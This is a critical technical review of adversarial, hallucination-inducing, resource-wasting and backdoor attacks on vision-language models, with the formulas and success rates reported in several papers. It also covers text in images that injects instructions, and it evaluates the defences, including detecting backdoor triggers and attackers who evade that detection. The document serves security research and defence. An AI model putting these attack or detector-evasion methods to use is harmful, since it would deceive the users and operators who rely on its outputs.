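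The sink attack shifts attention towards one token of the answer and away from the other tokens, including those of the image. Attention Hijacking instead makes the model attend more to the image, but the answer is still unrelated to what a person sees there. Methods that reduce hallucination by increasing attention to the image assume that the visual tokens describe the scene, which may not be true of an altered image.

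The researchers also used the attack to cause hallucination, with "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target output. They tested it on POPE questions that they hadn't used to compute the image. GPT-4o mini judged 95.6% of the answers wrong, compared with 22% for unaltered images. But the 95.6% mostly measures how often the model repeats the target sentence. POPE also asks about absent objects, where "No" is correct, so the judge must often have marked the answer wrong only because of "there is nothing in the image".

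Images computed on InternVL-2.5 had little effect on the other three models. The researchers suggest that attention patterns differ too much between models. The standard attacks transferred just as poorly, though, so the attention loss can't be the only reason.

### Features that match another scene

Attacks on features transfer better because many models use similar vision encoders. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia and colleagues made images resemble another picture. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use a written description as the target instead. Their attack, SAGA, changes the picture within a budget of 16/255 to maximise

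$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \cos\big(E_i(x_{adv}),\ T_i(y)\big)$$

where E_i and T_i are the image and text encoders of surrogate i, and y describes a different scene. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP.

SAGA uses attention only to choose where to change the picture. Kwak and colleagues record which areas of the original picture receive the most attention while Qwen3-VL-8B captions it. They then build a sequence of 30 regions, starting with the most attended area and moving outwards, and run 10 optimisation steps on each, 300 in total.

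They justify the sequence as a way to make good use of a limited amount of pixel change. However, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing the background doesn't reduce how much other regions can change. Steps used on one region do leave fewer for the others, because the total number of steps is fixed.

Their argument for the order rests on softmax. If a region H with a share m_H of the attention loses an amount Δ, every other region R should gain in proportion to what it already has:

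$$a'_R - a_R \approx a_R \cdot \frac{\Delta}{1 - m_H}$$

For example, if H falls from 40% to 30%, a region with 12% should rise to 14%. In their tests, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.41, so the prediction explains only about 17% of the variation. The attack's results are better evidence that the sequence helps, because the two strongest earlier methods used the same surrogates and budget:

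| Target model | SAGA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 62% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 25% |

On five open models, SAGA's success rate ranged from 25% for Gemma 3 4B to 67% for LLaVA-1.5. An attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity between the caption and the target description above 0.5, so a partial match can count. SAGA changed the pictures by an average of 2.7% of the brightness range, slightly less than the 3.2% for the two strongest earlier methods.

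### Two altered images among several

A model that reads a web page may receive many images, and someone who has placed an advertisement there controls only a few of them. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for this situation. Like AnyDoor, the attack uses universal perturbations, which work on any image. It uses two by default, each limited to 12/255. Ishmam and colleagues computed them on the open model Mantis-CLIP from 17,000 training examples.

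LAMP combines five losses. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two push the model's hidden states and attention away from their normal values. Another weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt, so that the attack works in any position. The remaining one, the "contagious" loss, is the closest to the sink attack:

$$L_{ctg} = -\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in N} a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

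N contains the visual tokens of the altered images, and C contains the text and the tokens of the clean images. The loss rewards attention from C to N in every layer and head. LAMP and the sink attack both draw attention to chosen tokens. In LAMP, these tokens come from the attacker's altered images, whereas the sink attack depends on a word that the model has written.

It isn't clear how much the contagious loss contributes. On Mantis-Eval, a benchmark with 217 questions, LAMP reached 73.4% with it, but Ishmam and colleagues give two different scores without it, 70.3% and 61.1%. The position of the altered images also raises doubts about the loss's role, because success fell only a little when the last two images were the altered ones. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so those images couldn't have affected the clean ones before them. The question and the answer come later and can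 attend to the altered images directly, which may account for much of the effect.

LAMP's success rate averaged 75.8% across seven models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. But any wrong answer counts as a success, including one the model would have given without the attack. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a statement about two photographs is true, guessing would be wrong half the time, and LAMP's success rate averaged 59.7%.

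LAMP clearly has an effect, since Mantis-CLIP gave wrong answers on NLVR2 in 52.7% of cases under LAMP and 19.3% under the weakest competing attack. The size of LAMP's lead is less certain because one competing attack has identical results on VILA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 for all five benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

LAMP also succeeded more often on most of the other models than on the one it was computed on, with rates of 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat and 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP. Attacks usually weaken when they transfer to other models. The higher rates may partly reflect how often those models answer incorrectly even without the attack.

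### Answers that don't end

Some attackers want to waste a company's computing time. They delay the marker that ends an answer, which makes the answer longer and each request more expensive. Earlier attacks of this kind produced long, repetitive text that users would notice. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides the extra text. The model first answers the question and then repeats a special marker token. Chat software normally removes this token before displaying the answer, so the user sees only a delay.

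The attack has three losses. The first rewards the model's normal answer, the second rewards the marker in each of the next 1,024 positions, and the third lowers the score of the end marker throughout. Zhang and colleagues had white-box access and optimised each image for 5,000 steps with 40 questions. They then tested it with 20 new ones. The attack succeeded if the answer reached the limit of 2,048 tokens:

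| Perturbation limit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiMo-VL-7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 29% | 66% | 3% |
| 32/255 | 44% | 73% | 55% |
| 64/255 | 72% | 84% | 68% |

At the highest limit, Qwen2.5-VL's answers grew from an average of 80 tokens to 1,543, about 19 times as long. The visible part also doubled, from 79 tokens to 160, so the attack isn't completely hidden. The tests used only ten photographs, and asking many questions about each one can't make up for that.

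Zhang and colleagues apply their limit of 64/255 after the model's image processor has rescaled the values. The change in the actual picture is therefore probably smaller than a quarter of the brightness range, which is what the limit would allow if it applied to pixels. Their examples show no conspicuous damage.

Images computed using the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL never made five other models, including the 3B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, generate text up to the token limit. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because each model handles special tokens differently. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which model a service runs and have its weights.

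A smaller budget may be enough if the attacker doesn't try to hide the extra text. *Attention Hijacking* includes a variant that only delays the end marker and shifts attention to the image. With a budget of 8/255 on InternVL-2.5, answers to new questions averaged more than 6,000 tokens, with a maximum of 10,000. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Visible edits that cause hallucination

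In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) also try to cause hallucination, but they allow visible changes to the image. They want a model to report an object that isn't there. In one example, GHOST reshapes the stem of a banana to look a little like the edge of a knife, and several models then report a knife.

GHOST doesn't optimise pixels. It starts from the picture's CLIP vector c₀ and searches for a new vector c that minimises

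$$-\log P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{question},\ \Pi(c)) \; + \; \lambda_1 \cos(c,\ T(\text{object})) \; + \; \lambda_2 \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a "Yes" when the model is asked whether the object is there. Π is a small network that converts the CLIP vector into the model's visual tokens. The second term keeps c from resembling a description of the object (T averages over several phrasings), and the third keeps c close to the original. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, then produces a new image from c and a partly noised copy of the original. GHOST discards the new image if an object detector finds the object in it.

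Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested GHOST on ten kinds of object, with up to 1,000 pictures for each. They chose pictures that had related content but not the object itself, and removed those in which the model already reported the object. GHOST succeeded on 29.9% of the remaining pictures for Qwen2.5-VL, 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in text before it answers.

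Forty people checked whether the object was really absent. They judged it absent in 86.3% of their responses for Qwen2.5-VL's images and 89% for LLaVA-1.6's, so some of the "hallucinations" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous picture.

Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o in 66.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58.6%. These rates probably cover only images that had already fooled Qwen2.5-VL. If so, about a fifth of the starting pictures led to an image that fooled GPT-4o. Yazdan Parast and colleagues attribute the transfer to false associations that models share. This is plausible, since a knife-like edge remains in the picture whichever encoder processes it.

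GHOST's 30% can't be compared with the sink attack's rise of about 6 points in the hallucinated sentence ratio. GHOST's figure comes from yes/no questions about one chosen object, and its starting rate is zero because Yazdan Parast and colleagues removed every picture that already produced a "Yes". The sentence ratio covers everything the model mentions in a free description, and it was already high on clean images. A model could wrongly answer "Yes" to a question about a knife and never mention one in a caption. To compare the attacks, researchers would have to ask the same yes/no questions about both sets of images and collect captions for both.

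### Readable text in the picture

An attacker can also write false information into the picture, for example by putting a label that reads "pear" on an apple. Vision-language models learn to read signs, documents and screenshots, and they use the words they read when they answer. The text can also be an instruction, such as a line in a scanned invoice that tells the model to report a different total. The attack works if the model treats the false information as true, or the instruction as a request from its user.

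An attacker can add text to a picture with any image editor, without gradients, a surrogate model or knowledge of the weights. The attacker can try the same picture on every model that reads text, and better reading doesn't by itself make a model safer. A pixel budget is a poor measure of how visible the change is, because a few letters can be obvious even though most pixels stay the same. But visibility matters only if someone looks at the picture, and when software sends documents or web pages straight to a model, the text may reach the model before any person sees it.

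### How the sink attack differs

The attacks vary most in what they need to know and whether they work on other models:

| Attack | What the loss rewards | What the attacker needs | Size of the change | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink attack | Attention to one token of the answer | Weights of a surrogate | 2/255 to 8/255 | Small rise in hallucination |
| Attention Hijacking | A chosen sentence and attention to the image | Weights of the target | 4/255 to 16/255 | Weak |
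| SAGA | Features that match another description | Open encoders and one open vision-language model | 16/255 | 35% to 68% on closed models |
| LAMP | Wrong answers and attention to the altered images | Weights of a surrogate | 12/255 in two images | 72% to 80% wrong answers |
| Hidden Tail | A normal answer, then repeated markers | Weights of the target | 16/255 to 64/255, after rescaling | None |
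| GHOST | "Yes" to a question about an absent object | Weights of a surrogate | Visible edits | 43% to 72% |
| Readable text | No loss | An image editor | Visible text | Possible on any model that reads text |

The sink attack, Attention Hijacking and LAMP all include attention in their losses. The sink attack differs in targeting a token from an answer the model generates itself, whereas Attention Hijacking fixes the target sentence in advance and LAMP uses known correct answers. Otherwise, the sink attack is an ordinary adversarial attack that uses gradients to alter the image within a limit on pixel changes.

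An attacker who wants a particular false description has stronger options than the sink attack. SAGA made LLaVA-1.5 describe the attacker's chosen scene in 67% of cases, but it used twice the sink attack's largest budget. Anyone who can see the picture would also notice that the caption describes a different one. The sink attack's captions still fit much of the picture, with slightly more errors than usual.

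## Which defences work against these attacks?

A defender can counter a backdoor by retraining the model, or by removing the trigger from the image before the model processes it. Yuan and colleagues tried one defence of each kind against BadToken on LLaVA-1.5. The sink attack doesn't change the weights, so retraining has no planted behaviour to remove. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the attack against methods that reduce ordinary hallucination, and against their own method, which ends an answer before a sink appears.

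### Fine-tuning a backdoored model

In the first test, a buyer has the weights and some clean images with correct descriptions, but doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The buyer trains the model on the clean set for three epochs (passes over the data), hoping that it will forget the backdoor. With the website invitation as the addition and "dog" to "cat" as the substitution, the backdoor then fired on these shares of test images:

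| Clean examples | Addition, with logo | Substitution, with logo | Substitution, no logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| 500 | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 96% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 87% | 30% |

Fine-tuning on 500 examples removed the addition completely, but the substitution mostly survived even 2,000. Longer training didn't help much. With 1,000 examples and five epochs, the success rate of the substitution settled at 90%. (The caption scores reported for the addition seem to come from another test. But its success rate also dropped quickly when the researchers varied the number of epochs, so the zeros are probably right.)

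Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning: their training connects the trigger to "cat", an object whose visual features the model has already learned, whereas an invitation to visit a website is unrelated to the picture and therefore easier to remove. This is plausible, but the website invitation is the only addition they tried to remove. Repeating the test with the false claim about Michael Jordan would show whether a meaningful sentence is harder to remove.

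Another possible reason is that the clean data contradict some behaviours more often than others. All 500 clean descriptions end without the invitation, so every one trains the model to leave it out. Only descriptions of dogs train it to write "dog", and a general collection of photographs may contain few dogs. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because the model became more likely to call dogs cats in ordinary pictures. That shouldn't have happened if the clean set had contained many correctly described dogs.

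A buyer wouldn't know to collect pictures of dogs. But a company adapting a model to driving would use many pictures of traffic lights anyway, which might weaken a swap of "red" and "green" more than these results suggest.

Fine-tuning also made the swap depend less on the logo. Before the defence, the swap was 97 percentage points more common with the logo than without it. After training on 2,000 examples, the difference was 57 points. Yuan and colleagues think the model partly forgot the link between trigger and behaviour. The buyer's model is now worse on ordinary pictures, misnaming dogs in 30% of them, but the backdoor is much easier to discover. The usual caption scores wouldn't reveal the problem, since BLEU-4 on clean images rose from 5.63 to 6.61.

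Yuan and colleagues cite a method for this defence that strengthens fine-tuning with a special optimisation procedure, but describe only ordinary retraining on clean data. A stronger version might remove more of the substitution.

### Purifying the picture

A customer of a hosted model can't retrain it, but can change a picture before sending it. Zero-shot image purification first applies a simple transformation such as blurring, which should destroy the trigger. A diffusion model then restores the lost detail. The customer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

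Yuan and colleagues tested this on four triggers:

| Trigger | Substitution, before | Substitution, after | Addition, before | Addition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 98% | 22% | 100% | 35% |
| Watermark | 94% | 39% | 96% | 37% |
| Patch | 99% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint noise | 80% | 71% | 41% | 35% |

The average fell from 92.8% to 49.5% for substitution and from 84.3% to 51.8% for addition, but the results varied widely between triggers. Purification stopped most attacks with a logo but none of the additions with a patch. The patch is often still recognisable in the purified pictures, which helps to explain this result. The diffusion model restores what the blur has damaged, and it can't distinguish a patch in the corner from what belongs in the scene.

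With the noise trigger, the model often swapped "dog" for "cat" even on pictures without the noise, before any purification. After purification, it did so on 73% of clean pictures and 71% of triggered ones, so the swap no longer depended on the trigger. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the backdoored model responds to errors from the diffusion model as if they were the noise trigger.

With the logo, purification left the captions' BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L scores almost unchanged, and the swap appeared on 4% of clean images, up from 1% before purification. Purification is a useful precaution against logos, but an attack success rate of 22% is still far too high for systems that interpret traffic lights or X-rays.

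The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defences. The table already shows one way to adapt, which is to use a patch instead of a logo. A patch may look more suspicious, but only if a person sees the picture. An attacker who expects purification could also train the backdoor on purified pictures, so that it responds to whatever remains of the trigger. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't combine purification with fine-tuning, although fine-tuning was better at removing the addition and purification was better at blocking the substitution.

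### Five methods against hallucination

The methods that Wang and colleagues chose intervene at different points. OPERA and VCD change how the model picks its words. OPERA penalises candidate answers that produce a bright column in the attention map. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) runs the model on the picture and on a distorted copy of it, then favours words that depend on the undistorted picture. In simplified form, it replaces the score s of each word w with

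$$s_{\mathrm{new}}(w) = (1+a)\, s(w \mid \text{picture}) - a\, s(w \mid \text{distorted picture})$$

where a is a positive constant. Suppose "dog" scores 4 with the picture and 1 with the distorted copy, while "bench" scores 3 and 3.5. With a = 1, the new score is 7 for "dog" and 2.5 for "bench". The model was inclined to mention a bench whatever it saw, and VCD makes that less likely.

Less is More and LRV-Instruction retrain the model. Less is More gives it extra training on when to produce the end marker, so that it stops before it runs out of visible things to describe. LRV-Instruction adds negative examples (instructions that don't fit the picture) to the training data, so that the model learns to recognise them as wrong. LURE corrects the model's text afterwards, without changing the model. A second vision-language model looks for objects that the first generated with low confidence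 and rewrites the answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats all five and brings hallucination back to the level of an undefended model. To check this, the defended models have to be compared with undefended ones, and the decoding rule matters a great deal. The table gives the hallucinated sentence ratio on clean images and the highest ratio under attack at any of the three budgets:

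| Model and defence | Clean | Attacked | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none, beam search | 59.6% | 65.1% | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, none, greedy search | 45.2% | 53.0% | 7.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, none, nucleus sampling | 48.0% | 55.7% | 7.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.3% | 55.9% | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.4% | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is More | 43.7% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, none, beam search | 58.1% | 64.6% | 6.5 |
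| MiniGPT-4, none, greedy search | 54.4% | 59.4% | 5.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, none, nucleus sampling | 54.0% | 61.3% | 7.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.7% | 60.8% | 17.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.2% | 71.4% | 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.6% | 60.0% | 11.4 |

OPERA is the easiest defence to judge because it always uses beam search. On LLaVA-1.5, the claim is wrong because the attack took away practically none of OPERA's benefit. OPERA lowered the share of sentences with hallucinations by 9.4 points on clean images and by 9.2 points on images attacked at a budget of 8/255. With OPERA, the attacked model hallucinated in 55.9% of its sentences, less than the undefended model did on clean images (59.6%).

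MiniGPT-4 gives the opposite result. OPERA lowered the ratio by 14.4 points on clean images, but by only 0.2 points under attack at a budget of 5/255. The attacked model's ratio with OPERA was 60.8%, higher than the undefended model's 58.1% on clean images. At the other two budgets, OPERA lowered the ratio by 4 to 6 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA fails because its designers considered only natural sinks. That might explain the result on MiniGPT-4 but not on LLaVA-1.5, where OPERA worked as well with the attack as without it. The LLaVA-1.5 result also doesn't fit the simple explanation that the attack adds errors by creating columns. If so, OPERA should have removed more errors from attacked captions than from clean ones, because it avoids columns.

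Wang and colleagues don't say which decoding rule they used with VCD and Less is More, and whether these defences appear to work depends on it. Under attack, Less is More is about 12 points better than undefended LLaVA-1.5 with beam search, but almost the same as undefended LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search. VCD looks helpful only when compared with beam search. Compared with greedy search or nucleus sampling, it already hallucinated more on clean images, and it was 7 to 9 points worse under attack.

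VCD's comparison may even favour the attacker. Suppose the altered pixels raise the score of "woman" for a picture of a man. If the distortion destroys the effect of those pixels, "woman" scores high with the picture and low with the distorted copy. VCD then raises its score further, as it would for a word with good visual support. This would fit the 11-point rise, the largest on LLaVA-1.5, but Wang and colleagues didn't examine individual words in this way.

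LRV-Instruction didn't work in this test even without an attack, since its ratio of 67.2% on clean images was higher than undefended MiniGPT-4's under any decoding rule. Wang and colleagues use it as their example of a broken defence, citing its hallucinated word ratio of 75.5% under attack, which was higher than the undefended model's. But its ratio was already 70.8% on clean images, compared with 62.8% for the undefended model, so the attack doesn't explain most of the difference between the two models.

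LURE lost its benefit under attack. Its ratio was 60.0%, higher than undefended MiniGPT-4's ratio on clean images with any decoding rule. If the second model reads the same altered picture, the attack may mislead it too.

The claim therefore holds for OPERA and LURE on MiniGPT-4, but not for OPERA on LLaVA-1.5. For the other methods, either the baseline is unclear or the defence didn't work in the first place. Like the main captioning results, these tests are reported without the number of images or any measure of uncertainty.

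### Stopping before the sink

Wang and colleagues also propose early stopping as a defence against their own attack, which means cutting an answer off before its first sink. They call this mitigation "adaptive", in the sense that the defender adapts to the attack rather than the reverse.

According to the paper, early stopping cuts the length of answers by 45.36% and their quality by 63.67%. Its detailed results show that these are the shares that remained, not the losses. Averaged over clean and attacked images, InstructBLIP's answers kept exactly 45.36% of their original length and 63.67% of their original quality score. These are the results on clean images:

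| Model | Words, normal | Words, stopped early | Quality, normal | Quality, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 102.9 | 46.5 | 8.58 | 5.55 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 79.7 | 51.1 | 8.81 | 6.39 |

The answers were 55% and 36% shorter, and their quality scores were 35% and 27% lower. Early stopping therefore lowers quality much less than the paper claims. It removes more text than claimed for InstructBLIP but less for MiniGPT-4. Since the score measures grammar and sentence structure, unfinished sentences probably account for much of the drop. A defender could delete an incomplete final sentence, which might improve the score but would shorten the answer further.

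Early stopping clearly helped only one of the two models, InstructBLIP. With early stopping, up to 70.0% of InstructBLIP's words counted as hallucinated under attack, less than the 77.3% for complete answers on clean images. For MiniGPT-4, the figure was 59.9%, compared with 56.0% for complete answers on clean images. MiniGPT-4's users would get answers a third shorter with almost no benefit.

Wang and colleagues name three other ideas for future work, which they didn't try: purification with diffusion models, a system prompt that warns the model about hallucination, and different instruction training. Purification could work better against the sink attack than against BadToken, because blurring should disturb a change of a few brightness levels more than it disturbs a solid patch. However, one of the two works they cite for this idea is about attacks that evade such purification.

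### Cleaning the training data

A developer who trains on outside data can look for poisoned examples before releasing the model. Rong and colleagues found that attention entropy separates clean from triggered pictures in some layers of LLaVA-1.5, and they use this difference to filter the training data. The developer discards examples with unusually concentrated attention and retrains on the rest. This method doesn't need a trusted clean dataset or a second model to judge the examples.

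This filter is a natural defence against attackers who can only add examples to a dataset. It can't help against BadToken as designed, because that attacker runs the training and would have no reason to apply the filter. But poisoned data could introduce the same behaviour into an honest developer's model, as it did with the "car" to "banana" swap in *BackdoorVLM*. The filter might not find those examples, because it measures attention only at the start of the answer.

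### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Ordinary fine-tuning is limited as a defence because its clean examples never show the model how to answer when the trigger is present. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this for language models in *Backdoor Collapse*. Their method, Locphylax, starts by planting additional backdoors with triggers that the defender knows. They observed that the model then represents the unknown backdoor and the new ones in similar ways.

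The defender next trains the model to answer normally again. This is possible for the new backdoors because the defender knows their triggers. If the hidden backdoor has moved close to the new ones, the same training should disable it too.

Lin and colleagues report that this defence reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across several benchmarks and model architectures, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 0.5% of the original. They also report that it works on different types of backdoor.

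The method's results are for text, and whether it would remove a word swap that depends on a logo is an open question. BadToken's backdoor involves the vision encoder as well as the language model, and the model must also respond to what the picture shows, so a known backdoor with a simple fixed answer may not end up close to it. A reasonable first experiment on LLaVA-1.5 would be for the defender to plant a word swap with a known logo instead.

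### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who knew the trigger could avoid it or teach the model to ignore it. Most methods for finding a trigger run the suspect model on many inputs and look for strange behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches the weights without running the model.

The test models are small language models that answer questions about capital cities. Normally they give the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one. When the question begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the user.

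The defender needs the original model from which the suspect was made, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in one of the clean versions, which serves as the reference. Let x_l[k] be the vector with which token k typically enters layer l, as measured on the trusted original. The raw score of the token is the average length of the change that ΔW makes to its output:

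$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|$$

Here M_l contains the matrices that first process the token in that part of the layer. If the suspect model has learned to respond to one specific token, that token's score should be high.

The raw score is nearly useless by itself, because some tokens score high in every fine-tuned version. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its normal range,

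$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where μ and s are the token's mean and standard deviation over pairs of clean models. To take invented numbers, a token with a raw score of 5.0, a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a z of 0.2. A token with a raw score of only 3.0, but a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, gets a z of 10 and is much more suspicious. The method looks at every second layer from 0 to 8 and returns the word-like token with the highest z. For the example above, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates.

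Unlike most of the tests described so far, these also included attackers who tried to evade the defence:

| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then filled them with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
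| Kept the trigger's score low during training | 0 of 2 |

The last attacker knew the defender's formula and added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed the same. Khilar tried four penalty strengths on two triggers, and the defence failed in all eight cases. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a defender who checked about ten candidates might have found it. But Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms checking that many candidates would produce.

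Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work.

BadToken would be harder to examine with this method, which ranks the entries of a vocabulary, because a logo isn't one of them. A defender could perhaps run a collection of common logos through the original encoder and rank those, but would miss any logo not in the collection. Model size may also matter, since the main tests used models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 7 billion. Khilar reviews a related method that looks for poisoned LoRA weights, and BadToken also uses LoRA training. That method separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the probability of ranking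 a poisoned model above a clean one was only 0.65.

Methods that run the suspect model have a mixed record as well. According to Khilar, the best of them detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms. It searches across 510 decoding configurations for inputs that capture attention the way a trigger would. In a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. These methods also searched for text triggers.

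Defences also have theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can find. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights deliberately. A backdoor learned from examples, like BadToken's, may leave more traces, but an attacker who publishes the weights can use either method.

### What the defender can reach

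Customers who have only an API can't use most of these methods. OPERA and early stopping need the attention weights, VCD and LURE need the model's scores for individual words, and the rest need the model's weights or training data. These customers can still purify the picture, as in the tests on BadToken, or put an important question to a second model from another developer, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. Against the sink attack, a second model with a different vision encoder is a better choice, because the attack transfers less well to it. Comparing the two models' answers works for a question such as whether the light is red, but is less useful for long captions, because even two uncompromised models will often disagree about details.

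An honest company that hosts its own model has full access to it and can combine several methods. For the sink attack, the easiest measure may be to change the decoding rule. LLaVA-1.5 had a lower hallucinated sentence ratio under attack with greedy search (53.0%) than on clean images with beam search (59.6%). The company could also monitor answers with a detector such as SinkProbe, although SinkProbe was tested only on text models and ordinary hallucinations.

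Someone who downloads a suspect model can fine-tune it, but should then test it on ordinary pictures from the intended use, because fine-tuning made BadToken's word swap appear more often on such pictures. For robots, Li and colleagues' method of masking suspicious visual tokens reduced attack success to 3–13% without changing the model, but the attack there caused a dangerous movement rather than a changed word. If the original model is known, it is simpler to use that instead, or to fine-tune it on trusted data. Comparing the two models' scores first would show whether the suspect's claimed advantage is large enough to justify the risk.
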